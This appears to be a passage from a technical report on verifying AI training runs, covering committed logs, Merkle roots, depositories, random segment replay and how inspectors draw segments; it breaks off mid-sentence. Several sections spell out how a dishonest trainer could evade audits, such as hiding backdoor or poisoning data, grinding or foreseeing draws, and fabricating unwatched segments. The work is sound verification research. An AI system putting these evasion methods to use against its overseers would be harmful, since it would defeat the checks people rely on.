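
The memorization test can't find added data because the inspector doesn't know which examples to test. The inspector has to notice that the weights moved further than expected in the segment with the additions, or replay that segment. If the trainer spreads the additions over much of the run, no segment stands out, but a few random replays would probably include an affected one. If the trainer deletes an equal amount of declared data to keep the movement normal, the inspector should be able to detect this with the test for skipped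 data.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer can add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being caught by any of these checks. Their tests therefore can't detect a small set of copyrighted texts, the few examples needed for a backdoor, or small direct edits to the weights. A trainer might hide larger additions by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while, but the team did not test this.

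Liu and Sharma later compared this memorization approach with their own, which replays 1% of all updates. Memorization could not reliably detect added sequences, while replay detected them almost every time at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. However, their practical version relies on an obfuscated program on the trainer's machine, and they assume the trainer cannot tamper with or imitate that program.

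The evidence for the memorization effect comes only from language models of up to 1 billion parameters. The effect became clearer as models grew, which is encouraging for larger ones, but it weakened towards the end of training. The test for skipped data did not give a useful estimate for the smallest Pythia model.

### Data that do not exist yet

None of this works directly for reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily in the later stages of training language models. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts are the training data, and they depend on the weights at the time, so nobody can hash them in advance. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the early commitment to reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to it either,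 or to methods that train several models together.

They offer a partial answer for data that arrive in instalments. The trainer computes a new seed from each instalment, and the seed fixes the order of the examples in it. Each instalment has to be large enough that the trainer can't try every order. Ten examples, for example, have only 3.6 million orders. An instalment also has to cover many batches, because the order within a batch hardly affects the update. In reinforcement learning, the trainer often generates fresh attempts after one or a few updates, so the seed has little order to fix.

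Liu and Sharma's trainer commits to the starting state and the update program at the beginning, then to each batch before using it. This suits data that arrive during the run, and it stops the trainer from replacing a batch after seeing its effect. But the trainer knows the current weights when it commits to a batch, so it could still design batches that steer the model towards weights it had already trained in secret. Every update would be genuine, and only the content of the batches might look suspicious.

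A trainer using reinforcement learning could at least commit to the tasks, the scoring program and the random seeds before training starts. The inspector would then have to regenerate the model's attempts as well as the updates. For a language model, this probably requires exact replay, because a rounding difference can change one word of an attempt and then all the words after it.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a more limited check for reinforcement learning. Its software adds every update and every step in the model's environment to a chain of hashes, and an auditor can regenerate the environment's steps from the same starting seed. This shows that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it, because the replay doesn't cover the optimizer or the state of the random-number generator.

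### Did the run use the committed data?

A dataset hash on its own doesn't show that the trainer used the dataset. Choi and colleagues use a seed that lets an inspector who has the hashes of all examples work out which examples belong in each segment. If the trainer also reveals the batch hashes for all 1,000 segments, the inspector can check the declared order of the entire run without seeing any data. The inspector still has to replay segments to find out whether those batches produced the recorded weights.

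This makes the dataset less private. The formula hashes each example without a salt, so anyone who has the list of hashes can test whether a known document is in the dataset.

A trainer who wants to reveal less could use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the inspector that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the trainer can have a third party record the hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and the training rules before training begins. The trainer can then show that its batches come from that dataset either by using a shared seed, which lets the inspector recompute the selection, or by keeping the selection secret and proving only that each example belongs to the dataset. Proof of membership alone would leave the trainer free to pick convenient batches, a weakness that one of the attacks in *zkUnlearner* exploits.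 The proofs are also slow, taking 17 to 31 seconds per update even though the system trains only small add-on matrices and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Even conclusive proof that a model was trained on a particular dataset doesn't show that the data were acceptable. In *ZKPROV* (2025), a designated authority authenticates the dataset, and the model's provider then proves, for a particular answer, that the model was trained on data the authority authenticated.

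A trainer who sees an auditor's test data before committing can forge training data to suit it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier works on proving properties of a model, such as its performance on an auditor's test data. Most either did not state when the trainer would see the test data or assumed that the trainer's data or model could be trusted.

In a master's thesis at TU Delft, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, Sharma (2026) tried to prove both that the training was correct and that the data were authorised. In the thesis's example, a bank suspects another company of training on its customer records. Before training, the bank publishes a commitment to the records it has authorised, and the company publishes one to its training data. The company later proves that it computed each update correctly from its committed data, and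 an auditor checks each training example against the bank's list without seeing the records. The protocol handles only linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than neural networks, and a proof takes up to about three seconds per update.

It also has an unsolved problem. The proof of training uses a commitment to the columns of the data table, while the check against the bank's list uses commitments to the table's rows. The protocol assumes that both contain the same data but does not enforce it, so a dishonest company might pass the check with one dataset and train on another.

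## What stops the trainer from changing its log once the challenge is known?

A commitment protects the inspector only if the trainer gives it, before the inspector chooses segments, to someone who will keep it unchanged until the trainer reveals those segments. A hash kept only in the trainer's own files doesn't protect the inspector, because the trainer can change the log and compute a new hash to match.

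### Repairing a segment on request

Without a deposit, a trainer that is asked for a false segment can run the declared training for the first time and hand over the real result. If it repairs segment 412 this way, segment 413 no longer follows from it. Asking for 413 as well doesn't help the inspector, because the trainer can repair that segment too, and then 414 is the one that no longer follows.

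Each repair requires computing one segment, which takes about 47 minutes on the whole cluster for a run like OPEN-1B, so the inspector could insist on an answer within minutes. But an honest trainer with terabyte-sized checkpoints might need that long just to fetch them from storage, so a deadline is a weak defence.

A root deposited before the challenge is a much stronger safeguard against changes to the log. If the trainer replaces checkpoint 412 to repair a segment, the new checkpoint has a different hash, so the repaired segment cannot match the root. If neighbouring segments share a checkpoint, the trainer also cannot join pieces of different runs at a boundary, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls "glue-ing".

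In addition to the root, Xia and colleagues include in the deposit the number of steps, the spacing of the checkpoints, the dataset's root, the hash of the final model, and the rule for drawing the sample. The rule names a *randomness beacon*, a service that publishes fresh random values at fixed times. Both sides register the rule before training. Otherwise, either side could wait for the random value and then argue for whichever way of converting it to segment numbers suits it best.

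### Where to deposit the root

A root is only 32 bytes, so storing it is easy. It is harder to find someone whom both sides trust to keep it and date it honestly. A date that is off by only a few minutes can ruin an inspection. Suppose the draw depends on the first random value published after the deposit. If the trainer can get a deposit made at 12:05 dated 12:00, it can look up the value published at 12:01, work out which segments that value selects, compute those honestly, and deposit the result.

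The simplest option is for the trainer to deposit the log's root hash with the inspector, who signs a receipt. In Xia and colleagues' protocol, the auditor checks the chain of hashes, acknowledges the deposit and records its time, and only a later beacon value can determine which segments are replayed. Shavit describes a similar exchange for monitored chips: a chip signs the hash of its weights, sends it to a server that the inspector trusts, and stops computing until the server confirms receipt. The trainer cannot backdate the receipt because only the inspector can sign it. If the inspector loses the root hash or disputes what it received, the trainer can produce the receipt. However, an outsider cannot rule out that the two agreed on a false date, which matters if the inspector is a national regulator and other countries rely on its findings.

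Spreading the deposit over several parties reduces this problem. Suppose the trainer needs signed receipts from three of four depositories, at most one of which is dishonest. Any two groups of three share at least two members. At least one of those two is honest and will not sign two different roots for the same run, so the trainer cannot obtain two valid roots. One depository can be offline without holding up the inspection. In general, tolerating *f* dishonest depositories takes 3*f* + 1 depositories in total. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) applies this to more than 3,000 witnesses that check and sign every new log entry, so that even 1,000 of them acting together cannot rewrite the history or show different people different versions. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) describes a protocol that prevents conflicting versions without any contact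 between witnesses.

A third option is a public log that anyone can read and nobody can quietly edit. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website, and browsers trust hundreds of organisations, called certificate authorities, to issue them. Some authorities have issued false certificates, which can let an attacker impersonate a website. The major browsers therefore require authorities to submit their certificates to the logs, where website owners can look for ones they never requested. False certificates from the authority Symantec came to light this way.

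Each of these logs is a Merkle tree that only grows. If a tree of eight entries has root R, and the operator adds eight more entries whose own tree has root S, the new root is H(1 ‖ R ‖ S). Anyone who kept R can ask for S, compute the new root, and confirm that the first eight entries are unchanged and in the same order.

When an authority submits a certificate, the log's operator replies with a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, typically up to 24 hours. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) describes two ways a dishonest operator can cheat. It can show different trees to different people, or it can issue a signed timestamp and never add the entry. A trainer with a colluding operator could exploit the second by collecting timestamps for 100 different roots, waiting until inspectors choose the segments, and having the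 operator add only a root that passes.

Browsers guard against this by demanding timestamps from at least two logs with different operators. None of the browsers that Treitz examined checks for itself that the certificate is in the log, partly because asking would reveal which websites the user visits. Treitz used software that searches a formal model of the protocol for attacks, and found that the basic system can reliably identify wrongdoers only if the log is honest. Chrome's extra check, in which a Google service looks up timestamps that volunteers' browsers have received, removes the need for an honest log. Letting users compare the roots they have seen doesn't remove that need, because it exposes an operator who shows different trees to different users but not one who leaves an entry out of every tree.

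An inspection is easier to protect than the web because the inspector looks up only one entry and has no browsing history to hide. The inspector can fetch the Merkle path and compare the log's root with the one outsiders see before allowing the draw of segments to replay. A day's delay hardly matters after weeks of training. A second log helps only if it is independent of the first. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) considers a second log for software updates but notes that the same group would run both.

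A blockchain is a public log that many computers maintain together, adding entries in batches called blocks. Su and colleagues post their roots on a blockchain and leave the checkpoints with the trainer. On a test network, this used about 801,833 units of gas, the network's measure of chargeable work, regardless of the number of segments in the run. They assume that nobody can alter the chain and that the trainer keeps its checkpoints available. Some networks occasionally replace their newest blocks with a competing version, so the inspector has to wait until the posted roots are final before allowing the draw of segments.

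| Where the root goes | Who could backdate it | Who could lose it | Who could show a different version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector, against a signed receipt | Trainer and inspector together | The inspector, though the trainer still has the receipt | The inspector, until the trainer produces the receipt |
| Four depositories, three of which must sign | Three of them together, if the latest date counts | All four at once | Two of them, together with the trainer |
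| A public log | The operator, by up to the permitted delay if outsiders keep watch | The operator, though outsiders may have copies | The operator, or a thief with its signing keys, until people compare roots |
| A blockchain | Anyone who controls enough of the network to rewrite it | Almost nobody | Anyone who can rewrite it, or the network itself for a short time |

A signed receipt and a copy of the root in a public log seem sufficient for a single inspector. The more elaborate arrangements are useful when people relying on the result don't trust the inspector.

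### What a timestamp proves

A timestamp on a root proves that the record behind it existed by that time, but the trainer could have written the record years earlier. If the record also includes a random value that became public on Monday, nobody can have finished it before Monday.

A timestamp shows that the log existed by a certain date, but not that the training took place. A trainer can fill 1,000 checkpoints with random numbers in an afternoon, hash them, and get a valid timestamp.

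An inspector mainly needs to know that the deposit was made before the segments to replay were drawn. The exact date matters more in ownership disputes, which Jia and colleagues designed their logs to settle.

### One root at the end or many along the way

Xia et al. and Su et al. both have the trainer deposit its log once, after the last step. The inspector can then draw segments from the whole run at once, which is an assumption behind the 5% figure. But the trainer has to keep every checkpoint until the draw. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 1,001 checkpoints of 96 gigabytes each take up about 96 terabytes.

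Nguyen and colleagues propose a root for each epoch, or pass through the data. The verifier draws some of that epoch's segments immediately, and the trainer deletes the rest. They estimate that this reduces storage for one network of 300,000 parameters from 2,312 megabytes to 140, and by a factor of 5 to 17 across all their networks. They did not build the ledger that would hold the roots. The saving depends on drawing epoch by epoch, so the trainer knows how many draws remain.

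A trainer could instead deposit a root every day and face a single draw at the end. This saves no storage, but it stops the trainer from rewriting the early part of the log after seeing how the run turned out. The inspector can also compare the pace of the deposits with the declared hardware. At 47 minutes per segment, a run like OPEN-1B should add about 31 segments a day. If the trainer deposits 300 in a day, it either has more chips than it declared or did not do the training that day. A pace that matches the hardware proves less, because a trainer could complete a run in secret and then deposit the log at a believable speed.

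Liu and Sharma go furthest by streaming a signed record of every update to a public website during training. Each record includes the hash of the one before it. The signing program uses a new key for each record, deriving it from a hash of the previous key, which it then retires. Someone who steals the current key therefore can't recover earlier keys to forge past records, though they could forge later ones.

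Frequent deposits are awkward for honest trainers because large runs sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint after a hardware fault or a sudden jump in the loss. The trainer would then need to leave the discarded segments in the log and add an entry naming the checkpoint it returned to. If trainers could delete discarded segments, a dishonest one could remove any false segment by claiming to have discarded it.

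### Several logs for the same run

Binding deposits are of little use if the trainer can make many of them. If it deposits 20 false logs, each with its own draw of segments to replay and a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 60 logs, it is 95%.

Publishing the roots is not enough to stop a trainer from switching logs, because a hash reveals nothing about its contents. A trainer could publish 20 roots in public logs under different names and later point to the one that passed. To prevent this, each run needs one identifier and one place of deposit before training starts, and inspectors must accept only the log deposited there.

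Where repeated attempts are legitimate, the inspector can at least count them. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, a scientist whose run fails may submit another, but the ledger keeps every submitted plan with its verdict, so readers can see how many attempts came before an accepted run.

This rule places little burden on honest trainers, who can still correct a mistake in a deposited log as long as they do so before the draw and the inspector keeps the old root along with the new one.

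A trainer can also divide one long run into many short ones, each of which supposedly starts where the previous one ended. This could keep every declared run below a legal size limit. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights with a declared seed. However, many companies legitimately continue training existing models, and they would need an exception that counts the earlier training as well.

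### Abandoning a run after a bad draw

Suppose the draw includes three false segments. The trainer could call the run a failed experiment, withdraw it, and resubmit the same log under a new identifier. With a 5% chance of passing each time, it would need 20 attempts on average, none requiring new training.

Withdrawing after the draw therefore has to count as failure. Liu and Sharma register each attempt and treat an aborted one as rejected. This rule alone would penalize a trainer whose connection drops halfway through, so their website saves its progress and can resume checking after a disconnection or a crash of the website itself.

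Su and colleagues require the provider to put down a deposit, some or all of which it loses if any replayed segment fails. In their example, a fine-tuning run of a million steps is divided into 500 segments. The required deposit is about $2,436 if the committee replays 5 segments, but only $181 if it replays 75, because cheating is then more likely to be caught. They assume that rounding differences cause 1 in 200 honest runs to fail, and the providers of those runs would lose money too. Deposits of this size might deter a cloud company from cutting corners, but would not deter a government that badly wants a forbidden model.

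Runs that stop before the inspector draws any segments need a more lenient rule, since developers often end unpromising experiments early. The inspector could keep these runs on the register and draw segments from the part that the trainer completed. An honest developer would then have to store the checkpoints of models it no longer wants.

### Claiming that a checkpoint was lost

Xia and colleagues' rule that a missing opening means rejection stops a dishonest trainer, who knows which of the chosen segments are false, from avoiding rejection by claiming to have lost exactly those. The rule may seem harsh to an honest trainer, since disks do fail.

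Suppose the inspector draws 29 segments from a log in which 10% are fabricated. The number of fabricated segments among the 29 is:

- none, with probability 0.9^29 ≈ 4.7%
- one, with probability 29 × 0.1 × 0.9^28 ≈ 15.2%
- two, with probability 406 × 0.1² × 0.9^27 ≈ 23.6% (there are 406 ways to choose two of the 29)

If the inspector excuses up to two missing openings, the trainer's chance of escaping detection rises from about 5% to about 44%. The inspector would have to draw 61 segments instead of 29 to bring it back down to 5%.

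If inspectors excuse no missing checkpoints, they will sometimes penalize honest trainers. Opening 29 scattered segments takes 58 checkpoints. If faults have destroyed one checkpoint in every 1,000, an honest trainer will be missing at least one of the 58 about 5.6% of the time. Keeping a second copy on independent disks would reduce this to about 0.006%, but would require another 96 terabytes of storage in the earlier example.

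A fairer rule is to excuse only losses that the trainer reports before the draw. Shortly before the draw, the trainer would read back every checkpoint and compare it with its hash, which takes one machine about four hours for the 8-billion-parameter model. The inspector would then exclude the unreadable segments, up to a limit of, say, 10 in 1,000. A dishonest trainer with 100 false segments would report 10 of them as unreadable, leaving 90 among the remaining 990. Its probability of escaping detection would be about 6%, far below 44%, because it has to choose which segments to report without knowing the draw.

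If the trainer loses a checkpoint after depositing its hash, it can rebuild the checkpoint by training again from the previous one. With exact replay, the rebuilt checkpoint is identical to the lost one, so it matches the deposited hash. A trainer who invented the checkpoint can't rebuild it this way, because training from the previous checkpoint doesn't produce it.

If replay is not exact, the rebuilt checkpoint has a different hash from the original, and the inspector has no original to compare it with. The inspector can still replay the two segments on either side of the gap as one, from the last checkpoint before the gap to the first one after it. This doubles the work and may require a looser tolerance, since rounding differences grow over a longer replay.

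None of these rules suits a fire that destroys hundreds of checkpoints at once. Shavit considered a similar case, in which an owner reports that many of its monitored chips have disappeared or been destroyed, and proposed investigating whether the owner is lying. For lost checkpoints, the inspector could also leave the run unverified until the trainer has repeated the missing part. An honest trainer might then have to pay for weeks of training twice.

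## What is lost if the trainer can foresee which segments will be replayed?

A binding deposit stops the trainer from changing its log after the draw, but it doesn't help if the trainer already knew the draw when it wrote the log. In the example with 1,000 segments, a trainer who knows all 29 draws in advance can compute only those segments honestly and be certain to escape detection. A trainer may also know only part of the draw, or learn it piece by piece during training.

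### Knowing part of the draw

Suppose the trainer learns 19 of the 29 numbers. It computes those 19 segments properly and puts its 100 false segments among the other 981. The 19 replays are then certain to succeed, so only the ten draws it doesn't know can catch it. If *h* is the number of hidden draws,

escape probability ≈ (1 − s)^h

The inspector still does the work of 29 replays but gets the protection of ten.

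| Draws the trainer knows | Hidden draws | Escape probability, 10% false | Escape probability, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 5% | 0.003% |
| 9 | 20 | 12% | 0.08% |
| 19 | 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 24 | 5 | 59% | 17% |
| 28 | 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 29 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

An inspector who suspects that 19 numbers have leaked can return to 5% by drawing 19 new ones.

A trainer that can't predict the exact draw can still evade inspection if it can narrow the draw to a small enough set of possibilities. Suppose it knows that the inspector will use one of 78 lists, each naming 29 of the 1,000 segments at random. About 100 segments will appear on none of the lists, since 1,000 × 0.971^78 ≈ 101. The trainer can put its false segments among those and escape whichever list the inspector uses. There must therefore be far too many possible draws for the trainer to prepare for all of them.

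### Replaying the largest updates

If the selection rule is published, the trainer can foresee every choice without a leak. In Proof-of-Learning, the inspector measures how far the weights moved between each pair of consecutive checkpoints and replays the Q largest updates in each epoch. Jia and colleagues had sensible reasons for this rule. Honest updates tend to be small, because large ones can overshoot. A forger who wants to save computation has to cover the same distance in fewer steps, so the false updates should be large and their errors easy to see. Replaying only a few updates also reduces the inspector's computation.

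They tested the rule on logs that joined two genuine pieces of training. In one, a new model trained from random weights for a while, and in the other, a stolen model trained for one more epoch. The only false update was the jump between the two. It was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, and much larger than any honest update, so replaying the largest update of each epoch would find it. The same number of random replays, 200 in a run of 78,000 steps, would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

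The rule is therefore far better than random sampling at finding a single break when the forger doesn't plan for it. But the ranking depends only on the log, which the trainer has first. The trainer can rank the updates, see which ones the inspector would replay, and revise the log until all of those are genuine. A commitment doesn't prevent this, because the trainer does it before committing.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer who knows Q may be able to evade the rule. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that a dishonest trainer can steer this kind of selection.

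The remedies that Jia and colleagues suggest include a larger Q and some additional random replays. With a larger Q, the trainer can falsify fewer segments but still knows which ones they are. For example, if the inspector replays the largest half of the updates, the trainer can fabricate the smaller half without risk.

The trainer can't predict which segments will be replayed at random. If the inspector adds 29 random replays, a trainer who fabricates 10% of the run escapes detection at most about 5% of the time, however it has arranged the ranking. Replays of the largest updates are foreseeable, so they add nothing against a trainer who has prepared for them, but they still catch a careless one, so it makes sense to keep both. Random replays would almost always miss a single well-hidden break.

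Xia and colleagues' program ranks training steps by how unusual their reported changes in loss and weights are. It then picks steps to replay at random, drawing 80% from the top 15% of the ranking and 20% from the rest. The trainer wrote the reports, so it can work out which steps are in the top group before the draw, but not which of those steps the inspector will pick.

They tried this on 200-step training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, with five false steps in each run. When the false steps used four times the declared learning rate, three of the five landed in the top group in every run. Ten draws would then hit at least one false step with a probability of 64%, compared with 23% for uniform draws. When the false steps were skipped updates, none of the five landed in the top group in two of the three runs, and the probability fell to 5%. Eight of the ten draws went to a group with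 nothing to find, so the inspector had the protection of only two draws. (These figures count only direct hits. Each replay also covers up to four earlier steps. With those included, the inspector would find a skipped update with a probability of 15% to 55%, compared with 55% for uniform draws.)

A trainer could arrange this deliberately by reporting ordinary values for its false steps. When Xia and colleagues simulated such a trainer, the top group contained no false steps. The inspector would then need 92 ranked draws for a 90% chance of a direct hit, compared with 74 uniform draws. In the learning-rate case, 19 ranked draws were enough. Ranking therefore takes about a quarter more draws than uniform sampling if the trainer manipulates its reports, but can take about three quarters fewer if it doesn't.

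The risk is greater with few draws. If there are four or fewer, rounding assigns all of them to the top group, so a trainer who keeps its false steps out of that group knows that none of them will be drawn.

The ranked audits reduced time less than they reduced the number of draws. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they took 49% and 67% less time than uniform audits in two learning-rate cases, but 38% more in a case with skipped updates. Xia and colleagues set the number of draws for these comparisons knowing which steps were false, which a real inspector wouldn't know.

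### SciCheck's epoch-by-epoch draws

SciCheck (Nguyen et al., November 2026) shows how a trainer can gradually learn which segments will be replayed. It is meant for research projects in which one scientist trains a network and another checks the work. After each epoch, the trainer posts a Merkle root to a shared ledger. The inspector then draws segments from that epoch using random values that appear only after the root, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, and the trainer deletes the rest.

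The inspector also does its own training run and compares its gradient statistics with the ones the trainer reports, but this comparison doesn't detect fabrication. Nguyen and colleagues tried three detectors against a forger that copied statistics from its own genuine training and added a little noise. The detectors rated a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The protection against fabricated runs therefore comes from replay.

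The faked runs described earlier used three types of network, with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. One classified particle-physics data, one distinguished cats from dogs, and one compressed and reconstructed handwritten digits. The trainer filled the part of the run it hadn't trained by repeatedly committing its last genuine checkpoint. The share of these runs that passed ten replays was close to the bound. With a tenth of the run fabricated, 31–49% passed, against a bound of 35%. With three tenths fabricated, 2–4% passed, against a bound of 3%. With half fabricated, none passed, against a bound of 0.1%. The inspector also rejected every run in which the trainer had flipped the signs of some gradients or corrupted some training examples, because these attacks alter steps throughout the run and any segment the inspector draws will fail.

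The measurements support the formula for a forger who can't see the draws. They don't test the epoch-by-epoch protocol, because Nguyen and colleagues drew all ten segments at the start of each run, did not implement the ledger, and used a forger who ignored the draws. The researchers point out that a trainer who watched the draws could do better.

### The unwatched end of the run

SciCheck makes a fixed number of draws, ten, and the trainer can count them. Once the tenth has appeared, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run and can fabricate it without risk.

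Ten random draws divide the run into eleven pieces, which by symmetry have the same average length. The last draw therefore falls, on average, 10/11 of the way through the run and leaves 1/11, or about 9%, unwatched. Because the trainer sees the draws only at the end of an epoch, the average is closer to 7% for a run of 25 epochs. With 29 draws instead of ten, the unwatched part would be about 1/30 of the run, or 3%.

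In some runs, much more of the training goes unwatched. The chance that all ten draws fall in the first 80% of the run is 0.8^10, or 11%, so in about one run in nine, at least the last fifth of the training is unwatched.

Two trainers would each like to fabricate the last 10% of a run. One can't see the draws and fabricates it anyway. It passes if all ten draws fall in the first 90%, which has a probability of 35%, and is caught the other 65% of the time. The other trainer sees each draw as it happens, so it fabricates the last 10% only in the 35% of cases where no draw falls there. In the other 65%, it trains honestly and passes. For this trainer, (1 − s)^k is the probability that it can cheat safely, and it never risks being caught. Seeing the draws isn't much help to a trainer who must hide something in one particular run, but this kind of inspection wouldn't deter a trainer who only wants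 to save computation whenever it can.

A trainer willing to take some risk doesn't have to wait for the tenth draw. With *h* draws still to come in the remaining share *r* of the run, its chance of escaping is about

(1 − s/r)^h

Suppose that eight of the ten draws have appeared by the halfway point, leaving two for the second half. (Eight or more appear by then in about one run in 18.) If the trainer then fabricates a tenth of the whole run, which is a fifth of the second half, it escapes detection with probability 0.8², or 64%, compared with 35% if it had seen none of the draws. If only two draws have appeared by the halfway point, the trainer knows that the inspector will check the second half closely, and it can stay honest.

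The end of the run is also a bad part to leave unchecked, because it produces the final weights. Language models retain their most recent training examples best, so a small amount of forbidden data would probably have more effect there than earlier.

### An independent chance for every segment

The trainer can exploit the draws because their total is fixed, so each one that appears means one fewer to come. Nguyen and colleagues propose, as future work, to check each segment independently with probability

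p = kℓ/N

where N is the number of steps in the run, ℓ is the number of steps in a segment, and *k* is the number of replays the inspector wants on average. The run has N/ℓ segments, so the expected number of replays is p × N/ℓ = k. After the trainer posts the root for an epoch, each segment in that epoch gets its own random decision. A trainer who has already seen 15 draws faces the same probability on the next segment as one who has seen none.

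Each false segment goes unchecked with probability 1 − p, so if there are *f* of them,

escape probability ≤ (1 − p)^f

(This assumes, as before, that a false segment always fails when replayed.) For 1,000 segments and an average of 29 replays, p is 2.9%. A trainer with 100 false segments escapes with probability 0.971^100, or 5.3%, compared with 4.5% for exactly 29 hidden draws. The two rules give similar results because, with n segments and a small *s*,

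(1 − k/n)^(sn) ≈ e^(−ks) ≈ (1 − s)^k

The inspector loses less than one percentage point, even if the trainer sees every earlier draw before deciding where to cheat.

The drawback is that the number of replays varies. In this example its standard deviation is about 5.3, so the inspector will usually have between 19 and 40 segments to replay. To be 99% sure of having enough capacity, it has to plan for about 42. It can't stop at 29, because a trainer who had counted 29 draws would again know that no later segments would be replayed. If the inspector is short of computing power, it can postpone some replays, since the trainer keeps the selected segments, but it must not cancel any.

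Liu and Sharma have built a system that selects individual updates this way. Their software commits to the state before and after each update, then hashes these commitments together with earlier records to get a random-looking number between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than p, which was 1% in their tests, the software replays the update. Because the draw comes from the commitment, a trainer could try many commitments to get a favourable draw, which is known as grinding. At 1%, the formula gives an escape probability of 37% for 100 false updates, 5% for 300, and 0.7% for 500. This probability depends on the number of false updates rather than their share of the run, so a trainer who fabricates a tenth of a long run is easier to catch than one who fabricates a tenth of a short run.

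Liu and Sharma prove a bound of this form assuming the draws are independent, but their worst case is weaker than 0.99^f. A replay compares the full optimizer state, but only a compressed sketch of the weights and one randomly chosen weight. A change designed to leave the sketch unaltered could therefore go undetected in a replay. In their experiments, detection rates for false training data closely matched predictions. The system slowed training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%.

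An inspector who needs a fixed number of replays can also set the number for each part of the run separately. For example, the trainer could deposit a root for each tenth of the run, after which the inspector draws one segment from that tenth. The trainer knows that one segment of the next tenth will be checked, but not which one, and the earlier draws don't help it guess. If the trainer makes 10% of the segments false in every part, it escapes detection with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, the same as with ten hidden draws from the whole run. Concentrating the false segments in fewer parts makes detection more likely, and if the trainer fabricates one whole part, the inspector is certain to draw a false segment. This rule needs at least one draw for every deposit, so ten draws would not be enough for SciCheck's 25 epochs.

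### Holding every draw until the run ends

Su and colleagues, like Xia and colleagues, draw the segments to replay only after the trainer has committed to the entire run. The trainer therefore can't observe any draws during training, and the inspector gets the full protection of a fixed number of replays, but the trainer has to store every checkpoint until the draw.

A trainer can safely delete a checkpoint only when it knows that the inspector won't ask for it, so any rule that allows early deletion must reveal part of the inspector's random selection. If each segment is selected independently, this reveals only decisions about segments that the trainer has already committed to.

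Storing every checkpoint is easy for SciCheck's networks, the largest of which needs only 3.8 gigabytes, but the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example needs 96 terabytes. If its trainer deposited a root every 40 segments and the inspector selected segments independently, the trainer would have to hold the 41 checkpoints of the current block and, by the end of the run, about 58 more for the selected segments, or about 9.5 terabytes in total. If the inspector replayed the selected segments promptly, the trainer could delete their checkpoints too and would need only about 4 terabytes.

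The trainer can also save space by making the segments longer. Su and colleagues went from a checkpoint at every step to one every 2,000 steps, which reduced the stored evidence by a factor of 1,996. However, each replay then takes longer, so the inspector can afford fewer of them. With the computing power for 29 of 1,000 segments, it could replay only about three of 100 segments that are ten times as long. How much protection this costs depends on where the false training is:

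- If the trainer fabricated one continuous tenth of the run, about ten of the 100 long segments are false. The escape probability rises from 5% to 0.9^3, or 73%.
- If it scattered 100 short false segments at random, about 65% of the long segments contain at least one. Three replays miss them all with a probability of about 4%, provided that the tolerance is tight enough to notice a single false stretch within a long segment.

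A forger who knows that the segments are long will therefore prefer one continuous stretch.

Even 96 terabytes of disk space probably costs little compared with weeks of training on a large cluster, so waiting until the end to draw segments seems better for a run of that size. Drawing them during the run makes more sense if the checkpoints are much larger, or if the inspector wants a chance to catch a dishonest trainer before the model is finished.

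## Where can an unpredictable draw come from when neither side trusts the other?

Somebody has to produce the random numbers, whether the inspector draws segments during the run or after it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the hash of a ledger's next block, and Su and colleagues assume a public source that nobody controls. A suitable draw has four properties:

- Nobody can predict it before the trainer deposits the root of its log.
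- Neither side can steer it.
- Outsiders can check it afterwards.
- It arrives on time.

### What a biased draw costs

A trainer who can predict the draw escapes detection with certainty. A trainer who can only reject draws it dislikes gains less. Suppose a false log passes a random draw with probability *e*, and the trainer can discard one draw and get another. It fails only if both draws include a false segment, so

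escape probability = 1 − (1 − e)^2

If *e* is 5%, this gives 9.75%. With R draws to choose from, the exponent is R. The inspector can compensate by replaying more segments. If 10% of the segments are false, the numbers are:

| Draws the trainer can choose from | Escape probability if one draw gives 5% | Replays needed to get back to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 29 |
| 2 | 9.75% | 35 |
| 4 | 19% | 42 |
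| 8 | 34% | 48 |
| 16 | 56% | 55 |
| 32 | 81% | 62 |
| 1,024 | almost 100% | 94 |

Each time the trainer's options double, the inspector needs six or seven more replays, so a small bias in the draw is tolerable if the inspector knows how large it can be. Extra replays don't help if the trainer can predict all of them.

Inspectors can misuse a redraw too. An inspector who wants to see one particular segment has a 2.9% chance of getting it in a single random draw, and a 5.7% chance with one redraw.

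### The inspector's private draw

The simplest method is for the inspector to draw the numbers on its own computer after the deposit, as Xia and colleagues did in their experiment. The draw is immediate, and if the inspector does wait for the deposit, there is no list to leak beforehand.

However, the trainer can't tell whether the numbers are random. Each opened segment reveals two checkpoints and the data between them, so an inspector who wanted to copy the final stage of training could ask for the last 29 segments. That would look suspicious, but asking for three of them wouldn't, because a random draw includes at least three of the last 29 about one time in 20.

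A corrupt inspector could also choose segments that it knows to be genuine. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists preventing auditors from biasing selections and protecting auditors from accusations of bias among its goals. An honest inspector who draws in private has no defence against such an accusation.

The inspector could write its list before the deposit and publish a hash of it, to show that nothing in the log influenced its choice. But the list has to stay secret until the deposit. The inspector could also still target the final stage of training, since everyone knows where that is.

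### A joint coin toss

Two parties can produce the draw together, much like the students in Rotem's notes who flip a coin over the internet:

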